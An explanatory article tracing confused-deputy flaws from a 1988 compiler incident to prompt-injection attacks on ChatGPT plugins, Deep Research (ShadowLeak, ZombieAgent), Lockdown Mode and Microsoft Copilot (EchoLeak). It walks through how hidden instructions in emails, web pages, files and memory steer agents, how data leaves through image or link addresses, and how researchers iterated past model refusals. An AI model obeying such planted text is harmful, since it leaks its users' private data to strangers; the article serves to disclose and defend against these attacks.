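# Confused-deputy flaws and cross-tool privilege escalation in language model tools and plugins

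## The confused deputy and language models that use tools

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for a party that lacks that authority. Authority means what a program is able and permitted to do, such as read a mailbox or send a request to a website. The term comes from a 1988 article about a compiler. Engineers later applied it to web browsers and now apply it to language models that can call tools, which are outside functions or services such as a mail reader or a file search. Plugins and connectors are product names for packaged tools.

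A model with tools has the authority of all of them, and some of what it reads comes from strangers. Cross-tool privilege escalation occurs when content from one tool causes the model to use another tool's authority. Researchers demonstrated it against ChatGPT's plugins in May 2023 and were still finding it three years later in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and create download links to stored files.

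### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team had made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a privilege called "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. SYSX also held Tymshare's billing records.

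A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the request because the compiler could write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Every permission check in this story correctly determined whether the compiler could write to that file, as it was built to do. The user had no right to write there, but the request contained no information about the user.

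Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra license, although nobody had changed the code. The license was intended for the statistics, but it also changed what the debugging option could do.

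Tymshare patched the system by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could specify which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open the billing file under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file had also grown, and took fourteen ANDs and ORs the last time Hardy wrote it down. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, while new restrictions broke programs that had worked.

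### Ambient authority, capabilities and the web

The compiler's license was what security researchers call ambient authority. It applied to everything the compiler did, and the compiler never had to name it in a request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines the term as authority "exercised, but not selected" by its user. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone judged worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program gives a file name without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails.

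Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants a specific right to it. A compiler built this way holds one capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes it another for the debugging output file. If the customer knows the billing file's name but has no capability for it, the compiler cannot refer to that file on the customer's behalf, so it does not need to check whether the file is sensitive. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They argue that a system based on access lists can never have it, because such a system stores permissions with the resource, so programs need a separate set of names to request access.

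Hardy had an interest in the argument because his company built KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He also warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Most everyday systems kept ambient authority. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents, is one of several recent attempts to apply the capability idea to language models.

Cross-site request forgery is the web's version of the compiler problem. When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that identifies the session. The browser then attaches the cookie to requests it sends to that site, including requests caused by other pages. CS 161's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a chapter of a university security textbook, gives a harmless example in which an attacker gets a victim to click a link to a site's logout address, the browser adds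 the cookie, and the site logs the victim out. The same mechanism applies to a bank transfer. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the technical standard for cookies, traces the flaw to ambient authority. The address specifies the action and the cookie supplies the permission, so an attacker who controls only the address can act with the user's permission. The standard suggests treating web addresses as capabilities, with the secret inside the address, but adds that this is not a complete solution.

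At Tymshare, the person running the program caused the damage, whereas in request forgery that person is the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote a page that the browser loaded. Language models can fail in both ways.

### The tool-call loop

A language model produces text and runs nothing by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual process. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and adds the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or gives its final answer. A model that chooses tool calls and reads their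 results in such a loop is an agent.

The request in this loop is much like the compiler's request to open a file. It has a tool name and arguments, but no field that records whose words led to it. The application typically runs the tool with whatever access the user or the company has connected, so the authority is ambient.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

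$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's next action, $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is stored memory. The last three make up the context, which is all the text the model reads to produce its next output. An email from a stranger enters through $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, and the model conditions on it just as it does on the user's own words.

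SQL injection is a similar flaw that developers have largely learned to prevent. An attacker types text into a web form, and the site's database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's text separately, so the database cannot treat the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from the text so far, without an inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give it less weight, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that all of these methods try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

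Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the model reads and follows instructions placed in untrusted content, which is any text that someone other than the user or operator could have written, such as an incoming email or a web page. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker without access to the model can leave text where an application will later retrieve it. They found that hidden text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when its sidebar read that page. They also showed that such text could control whether and how a model called other services, and they compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

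Models can refuse hostile instructions even without this boundary. Willison (2025) wrote in June of that year, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, that there was a "very good chance" that a model would follow a hostile instruction on a page it was summarising. The odds have shifted since. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attempts against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. The most effective attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 was disguised as routine office correspondence and worked half the time in testing.

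In August 2026 Willison described a newer test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. It used 72 injection scenarios against Claude Code, a programming agent, with an automatic check on risky actions turned on. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such check could stop a harmful step that looks like ordinary project setup. So an attacker's chances now vary widely with the model and the attack, while what the attacker gains from a success still depends on the tools.

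### Whose permission is missing

People use "confused deputy" for two different failures of agents, and a repair for one can leave the other untouched.

In the definition that Siu and colleagues give, the user is the one who lacks permission. They represent permissions as a set $R$ of ordered pairs, where $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target and

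$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

One example is an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so it answers. Like the compiler in Hardy's example, the agent uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. In principle, the remedy is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions instead of its own.

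David C applies the term more widely, to any privileged component that an attacker with fewer privileges can coerce into making a request. That covers an assistant whose user has every right to open a file, while the stranger who wrote the email in the user's inbox has none. In the same notation (the paper does not write this one out), the condition would be

$$(s_{author}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{user}, s_{target}) \in R \ \text{ and } \ (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

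Most of the public cases since 2023 have this form, as does cross-site request forgery on the web. Limiting the agent to the user's permissions doesn't prevent these attacks, because those are the permissions the attacker wants to use. Even if a vendor's assistant shows users only what they could already see, it can still send all of that data to someone else.

Siu and colleagues classify these cases as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an action that follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's task. The second condition is needed because many outside instructions are fine to follow. For example, a user who asks for help with dinner wants the assistant to follow a stranger's recipe that says to bake at 350°F. Software that flags anything resembling an instruction has trouble for the same reason.

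In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment methods. Buying ingredients serves the task, so this does not meet the two-part condition. The paper still counts it as a violation, since only the user should choose how to pay. The source check in the paper's final formula would also let the purchase through, because it allows any outside instruction whose action serves the task. Only the permission set, which presumably has no pair linking a recipe site to a payment method, could still block the purchase. Checking whether an action serves the task is useful, but it does not replace checking what the author of the text had a right to do.

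David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up a file to answer the email, which is the sort of task people install it for.

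### An assistant with three tools

Suppose an assistant has a mail reader, a file search and a web fetcher, all connected to one person's accounts. A stranger knows that person's email address and owns a website.

| Tool | What the stranger can do alone | What the stranger can do through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Send a message, but read nothing in the mailbox | Put text into the model's context and influence which other messages it opens |
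| File search | Nothing | Influence what the search looks for and bring the results into the context |
| Web fetcher | Run a website and read its log of requests | Cause a request to that website that carries text from the files |

Everything in the right-hand column depends on the model following the stranger's text. If it does, a stranger who could only send mail can now read private files without breaking into any account.

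Each tool would pass a security review by itself. The mail reader cannot send anything, the file search shows people only their own files, and the web fetcher never touches private data. The danger comes from combining tools, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. With $n$ tools, any of the $n$ can bring in the attacker's text, and any of the other $n-1$ can be the one whose authority the text uses, which makes $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Order matters because an email that triggers a file search is a different attack from a file that triggers a mailbox search. Three tools give 6 pairs and ten give 90. A reviewer who checks ten tools one at a time examines none of those 90 pairs. An eleventh tool adds 20 more, and it can make an old tool dangerous without any change to that tool's code, much as the license made Tymshare's compiler dangerous.

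The pair count is too high in some ways and too low in others. Many pairs are harmless because some tools, such as a calculator, neither bring in outside text nor send anything out. OpenAI uses a finer method from conventional security engineering, which separates sources (ways for an attacker to influence the system) from sinks (abilities that become dangerous in the wrong context). If four of ten tools can bring in outside text and three can send or change something, at most 12 combinations need attention. But the pair count also misses longer chains. The theft in the example takes three tools in a row, and ten tools allow eight times as many ordered triples as ordered pairs. The count also leaves out single tools that are both source and sink.

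Combinations of tools still need review, but often nobody is in a position to do it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets users combine tools from different suppliers, and Willison complains that no vendor can protect people who do this. These combinations also fit awkwardly into the system of CVEs, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. A dangerous combination can get a CVE like any other bug if one company makes the assistant and all its tools, but when the user has combined tools from three companies, it is much less clear whose product contains the flaw.

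### The lethal trifecta and the image that carries data out

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, offers a test of the whole set of tools that avoids the counting. He argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The assistant in the example has all three. The test covers only theft, and an agent that can delete files or make payments can do harm at a stranger's suggestion without sending any data out.

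Private data and untrusted content are usually easy to spot in a list of tools. The outgoing channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the system, is harder to spot because it may not be a tool. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the most common one. Requesting a web page sends its full address to the server, which commonly logs it. If the address contains a line from someone's private file, the server's owner can read that line in the log, even if the page does not exist.

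Chat windows that display images can leak private data automatically. Many chat windows display formatted text, which can include an image that the model specifies by its address. The window has to request that address to show the image. If injected instructions have led the model to put private data in the address, the request sends the data out when the answer appears on the screen, and the image can be too small to notice. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no action by the victim beyond normal use, and one-click if the victim only has to click a link. An assistant without a web fetcher can still leak data through images, and a review of its tools would not show this.

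The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this channel to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft responded in May with a rule that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

A milder fix is an allowlist, which permits requests to listed destinations and refuses all others. But OpenAI points out that many respectable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a permitted site and end at the attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

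Even so, vendors have done most of their patching on the outgoing channel. Willison listed more than a dozen products with data-theft flaws of this type between April 2023 and mid-2025, and found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outgoing channel. He thinks that channel is the easiest of the three parts to remove without making the product much less useful. Such a fix leaves the model as open to a stranger's instructions as before. OpenAI acknowledges that in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from June 2026 that limits outgoing requests, an injection in a cached web page or an uploaded file can still change the answer the user gets.

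## ChatGPT: from plugins in 2023 to connectors in 2026

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in spring 2023. They let the model use other companies' services to search for flights, fetch web pages or read mail. Outside developers wrote most of them, and a user could switch on several at once. Johann Rehberger, who had reported the leaking images to OpenAI that April, also looked at whether text fetched by one plugin could make ChatGPT use another.

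### One plugin calls another

In *ChatGPT Plugins*, a May 2023 post, Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page whose text led it to search for flights through the travel company Expedia's plugin. The user had not asked about flights and did not have to approve the search. Rehberger named the flaw cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery on the web.

Rehberger acknowledged that an unwanted flight search wastes only some time and computing, but a web page could have steered a plugin that buys groceries in the same way. He looked for a plugin with more authority and found one made by Zapier, a company that links online services together. Its plugin let ChatGPT read a user's email, stored files and Slack messages. The user connected it by approving access through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a person's account at another without learning the password.

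In the demonstration described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, the user asked ChatGPT to visit a page with WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages. Text on that page led ChatGPT to read the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it, and use WebPilot again to send the summary to the attacker's server. The attacker did not need to own the page, only to be able to add text to it. On 19 May 2023, Willison wrote in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that this was the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen.

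### Zapier's confirmation

ChatGPT's request to Zapier carried the user's genuine authorisation, but Zapier, like the operating system at Tymshare, could not determine who had instigated the request.

Zapier quickly changed its plugin to require user confirmation, and Rehberger stressed that this confirmation had to be authenticated. The user has to confirm somewhere the model cannot act, such as Zapier's own website, where the user is signed in separately. A button or link inside the chat would not have been enough, because an attacker whose text was already steering ChatGPT could also tell it to follow the link.

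This made the plugin less convenient. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif felt that having to go to Zapier's website to approve each request made the product worse to use. Saif was also developing a plugin, and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground for data as sensitive as email.

Zapier's change also protected only Zapier's users, and every other developer had to build something similar. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for all of them. He proposed that one plugin should not be able to call another by default, at least where the stakes are high, and that users should see which plugin ChatGPT was about to call and what data it would send. He also asked why plugins had access to the entire conversation.

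### A rule for the plugin store

OpenAI responded by stating in its plugin store criteria that it would reject plugins that took actions without first asking the user to confirm. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger welcomed the rule and then looked at whether OpenAI was applying it.

He collected the descriptions of all 445 plugins that OpenAI had approved at the time and found that 51, about 11 per cent, used OAuth. Such a plugin probably acts in the user's name and may reach personal data or company systems. Over several weeks he tested a few of these plugins and found more that a web page could control. The consequences ranged from exposed personal data to code running on remote machines. Because he tested only a few, it is unclear how many of the 51 had the flaw.

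His main example was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to a user's account on the code-hosting site GitHub. In his demonstration, ChatGPT read a hostile web page and used the plugin to make all the user's private repositories public. The plugin did not require confirmation, yet it was still in the store.

Once the repositories were public, anyone could read the code on GitHub, so ChatGPT did not have to send anything to the attacker. A check on images or links would not have stopped the attack.

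Soon afterwards a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks, without being asked. The user had switched on Chat with Code and Link Reader, another plugin that fetched pages. This was apparently an accident, with no attacker involved. The story reached the front page of a popular programmers' forum, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for breaking the confirmation rule, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Rehberger had already contacted OpenAI about such flaws at least four times over several months and heard little back. Some of the plugin developers he wrote to never answered.

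Other plugins remained vulnerable after the removal. In a later Embrace The Red post, *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger wrote that OpenAI was still not enforcing its rule consistently.

It was also unclear whether the rule, which called for confirmation before an action, covered reading a file. A developer might reasonably think it didn't. Rehberger pointed out that ChatGPT's version of the flaw also affects reading. The reply to a forged request enters the model's context, and the model had several ways to send it on. On the web, forged requests are dangerous mainly when they change something, because browsers keep one site's data away from another site's scripts and the attacker usually can't see the reply.

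Plugins had more conventional flaws too. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Plugin Vulnerabilities Exposed Data, Accounts* reports that Salt Security found weaknesses in several plugins in the summer of 2023. One, in AskTheCode, could have let an attacker take over a victim's GitHub account without the victim clicking anything. The companies involved patched these flaws over the following months. Developers can usually fix a faulty login check by correcting its code, but cross-plugin request forgery was harder to fix because WebPilot and Zapier had each done what their users installed them to do.

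### From images to links

Most of the fixes OpenAI published after 2023 address ways data can leave ChatGPT. Rehberger reported one of these ways, the image leak, on 9 April 2023, shortly after another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found it independently. Rehberger explained that plugins would let attackers exploit it remotely. OpenAI at first told him that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no change.

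OpenAI later added a check on image addresses, known as url_safe. Seen from outside, the effect was that images could often load only from a limited set of known and trusted sites, according to *ShadowLeak*, a September 2025 account by the network security company Radware. Radware considered such limits a real obstacle to attackers but "not foolproof". *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable when GPT-5 was OpenAI's latest model, supports that caution. It lists seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to take private information from a user's memories and chat history, and a way around the product's safety mechanisms.

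By 2025 the check also covered too little. It was a response to a leak in which the user's own chat window loaded an image. ChatGPT could now open web pages itself, from OpenAI's servers, and Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses it could visit that way.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2025, is an agent that reads web pages and documents for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to private sources such as Gmail or GitHub through connectors, which replaced plugins. Connecting Gmail while web access is on combines all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta in a single product.

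In Radware's attack, the attacker sends the victim an email that looks like office business but contains instructions for the agent, which can be invisible to a human reader. When the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent reads this email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It takes an employee's name and address from the genuine email, adds them to a web address on the attacker's server, and opens that web address. The victim does not approve this step and sees no sign of it.

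The request also leaves no trace on the victim's computer or company network, because it comes from OpenAI's servers. An employer monitoring its own web traffic would have seen only an employee using ChatGPT. This was the main difference from the image leaks, which a company had some chance of catching in the browser.

Radware's researchers needed many attempts. The agent flagged plain instructions to send out personal data as malicious and refused them, along with several disguised versions. It also tried to search for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The agent displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers revise the email. They report that persuading the model the task was legitimate was "relatively easy", and that the software that carried out its requests was harder to get past. Their final version worked every time in repeated tests.

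Radware does not give the number of tests, and a perfect score for one polished email in one setting is weak evidence of how often an average attack would work. The result does show a weakness in relying on the model to refuse, because attackers can practise on their own accounts until something works and only then email a victim.

Radware demonstrated the theft only with Gmail but argued that any connector that brings in text would work, including shared files, calendar invitations and chat messages. That seems likely, because the data left through the browsing tool and Gmail was only its source. Radware suggested removing hidden text from emails before the agent reads them, though it expected only limited benefit. It had more confidence in monitoring whether an agent's actions still match what the user asked for. Radware was recruiting testers for a product to protect agents at the time,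 so it had a commercial interest in the second suggestion.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

### ZombieAgent

Eight days after that publication, Radware sent OpenAI a second report. It described a way around the repair, which the company later named ZombieAgent.

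According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from modifying web addresses. The agent could open a link only exactly as it had received it, even when explicitly told to add something. This was a sensible response to the earlier attacks, because both the image-based attacks and ShadowLeak depended on the model writing private data into an address.

But the agent could still choose which links to open and in what order, and those choices can carry information even if every address stays the same. Radware's attack used links the attacker had prepared in advance. The attacker's server could reconstruct the private data from the ones ChatGPT opened, even though the agent never broke the rule. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report on the finding, says that the bypass took "modest effort" and effectively revived ShadowLeak.

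The new attack also worked outside Deep Research. Radware showed it working when a user asked ChatGPT to do anything with a connected Gmail account, and when a user gave ChatGPT a file containing hostile instructions. In one version, the attack stole email addresses from the victim's inbox. The attacker's server could then send the same hostile email to those addresses, spreading the attack from one inbox to the next.

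The most serious version involved memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT keep facts about a user between conversations. An attacker who can write to memory needs to succeed only once, because ChatGPT rereads the planted instructions in every later chat. OpenAI had foreseen this and barred any chat that had used a connector from then using memory. It also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's links if they came from memory.

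Radware found that OpenAI's first rule stopped ChatGPT from going from a connector to memory, but still let it read memory first and use a connector afterwards. An uploaded file could also change what was in memory, so Radware used one to plant an instruction that sent ChatGPT to an email from the attacker at the start of each exchange. The links were in the email, so the second rule did not apply to them.

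Radware also altered the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack does not depend on stealing data, so it would work even if no data could leave ChatGPT.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and passed the report to OpenAI four days later. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after Radware's report. It had fixed ShadowLeak in about seven weeks. Radware (2026) announced the ZombieAgent finding on 8 January.

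### What OpenAI checks before opening a link

In its second fix, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links found in emails unless the links appeared in a well-known public index, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, an aggregator's summary of the coverage.

This matches the account OpenAI published on 28 January 2026. OpenAI keeps an index of web addresses that a crawler has found on public pages. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically only if its exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the system either has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

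The check is useful because the crawler is independent. An address that already existed on the public web is unlikely to contain a secret from one user's mailbox. The check is stronger than an allowlist of whole sites, because a respected site can still receive an address with private data in it. It is also stronger than the rule that ZombieAgent defeated, because the crawler will probably never have encountered a link that an attacker has just made up for an email, even if ChatGPT receives that link unaltered.

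OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this mechanism Safe Url and says it is meant to detect when something the assistant learned in a conversation is about to go to a third party. The index provides a narrower check, since it can show only whether an address was already public. By early 2026 the mechanism covered page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, where ShadowLeak had occurred. OpenAI used a related method for small programs that ChatGPT writes and runs inside the product, which run in a sandbox, a closed environment that is meant to detect unexpected communication and ask the user for consent.

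OpenAI says the link check should prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it requests, but does not promise that the page at that address is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

Data could also leak through the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code, which should have no connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) revealed on 30 March that this environment had a hidden path to the outside. A single malicious prompt in an otherwise ordinary conversation could have sent out the user's messages and uploaded files, as could a customised version of ChatGPT built with a hidden purpose. The flaw was in the isolation of the code environment, which is a separate part of the product from the tool that opens links.

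OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and closed the path on 20 February, before the researchers published. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no sign that anyone exploited it.

### Lockdown Mode

A week before that repair, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that takes a blunter approach. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 13 February 2026) presents it as an option for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI first offered it to organisations on certain plans, including those for large companies, schools and healthcare, and began extending it to personal accounts and small businesses on 4 June.

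OpenAI calls the setting "deterministic". The setting switches features off in the software around the model, so the limits hold however persuasive an injected instruction is. OpenAI disabled a feature entirely where it could not guarantee that the feature would keep data safe. The table is based on OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in early December 2026.

| Part of ChatGPT | With Lockdown Mode on |
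|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give them network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though ChatGPT can still work on uploaded files |
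| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Network access unchanged |

Most of the attack routes in this history appear in the table's upper rows. With the setting on, ShadowLeak would have had no Deep Research agent to steer, and the image leak would have had no image to load. Files and memory are unchanged, so a file can still bring in hostile instructions, and ZombieAgent used both features. OpenAI aims to stop only the last stage of a theft, when data leaves.

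Connected apps are the hardest part to lock down, because many people in sensitive jobs need them. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, when either conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode.

OpenAI advises these administrators against any use of untrusted apps, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app unless they can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. A comment on a page that outsiders can read could send data out even if the app itself is reliable. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, since it changes nothing that an attacker could observe, but it can still supply private data that another action then leaks.

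This advice is better than a plain list of approved apps because it accounts for who can see the effect of each action. It is also demanding, because an administrator has to know who can see every record and channel an app can write to, and keep track as colleagues change their sharing settings.

Willison (2026) wrote on 5 June that the setting's existence implied that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a sufficiently determined data thief. He also quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who said that the mode was not meant for everyone and that the loss of features was worthwhile for people at elevated risk. The two statements are compatible because most users are unlikely to attract a determined attacker, but those who do have only the default protection until they change the setting.

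For everyone else, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. The labels mark certain features that connect to a network and carry risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. OpenAI intends to remove a label once it judges that its safeguards make the feature safe enough for general use.

### The preview window

Researchers bypassed Lockdown Mode within months. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported on 5 November that Check Point had done so through a feature largely unrelated to browsing or connectors.

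When ChatGPT writes code for a web page, it can show a preview. Running such code is risky, so OpenAI placed the preview in a sandbox that kept the code away from ChatGPT's own data, such as its cookies, and prevented it from contacting outside servers without the user's consent. ChatGPT also intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, and anything opened in one was not subject to the sandbox's limits. Check Point found a way to reach the pop-up function despite the interception.

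An attack could begin with a crafted prompt, a malicious customised ChatGPT or a shared conversation. It could send out the contents of the user's chats, and in the desktop application this required no click. The attacker also controlled what the pop-up displayed and could use it to show a fake ChatGPT update and persuade the user to install malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, about seven weeks before the news reports. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the fix on its servers.

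Lockdown Mode worked as OpenAI designed it to for browsing, images and Deep Research. But OpenAI's promise covered outgoing requests in general, and the preview could also make them. A company that disables every outgoing channel it has listed can still miss one that nobody recognized as a channel.

The same preview had a second flaw. In late October, a week before the Check Point news, Parameter Labs described how an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link. One click on the preview ran the attacker's code as part of ChatGPT's website, with access to the victim's signed-in session. The code could make requests to ChatGPT in the victim's name and take over the account. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different. In this attack the victim's browser is the confused deputy, and the attacker does not need to manipulate the model.

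OpenAI's public description of the danger has changed over the same period. In mid-2026 its FAQ stated that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. By early December, OpenAI had replaced that answer with one that calls injection "a known security risk" whenever an AI system processes untrusted content. On the same page, OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode should substantially reduce the risk of data theft but cannot rule it out. It says risk may remain from apps that users leave enabled, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and undiscovered techniques.

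## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated data leaks from 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to companies alongside its office software, has access to a user's mailbox from the start, whereas a ChatGPT user has to connect a mailbox before an attacker can reach it through the model. In June 2025 a research team showed that a single email could make Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then, but other researchers soon found new ones, and in December 2026 the original team announced three more.

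### What Copilot can reach

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the company's data through Microsoft Graph, a service that gives programs access to a company's Microsoft accounts. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the sources Copilot searches: the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Copilot then puts the question and whatever seems relevant into the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a model answer from documents that weren't in its training data.

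Only a company's own staff can use its Copilot, but anyone can send them email. Copilot's search retrieves text relevant to the question, which can include a stranger's email. An employee who asks what a supplier will charge next year probably wants Copilot to read both the supplier's latest email and the internal budget. Both then enter the same context, where nothing firmly separates the supplier's words from the employee's request.

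Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it. John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that it shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much this includes. An attacker whose email steers Copilot can take more data if the employee using it has broader access.

Microsoft has over 80 products called Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. Two are relevant here: Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product with access to company mail and files, and Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. Their flaws are separate, although researchers have reused at least one attack technique from the consumer product against the business one.

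### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot's search retrieves the email and the model follows the instructions. Private data then leaves through an image in Copilot's answer without the employee clicking anything, which makes the attack zero-click. Microsoft had four controls that might have interrupted or exposed the attack.

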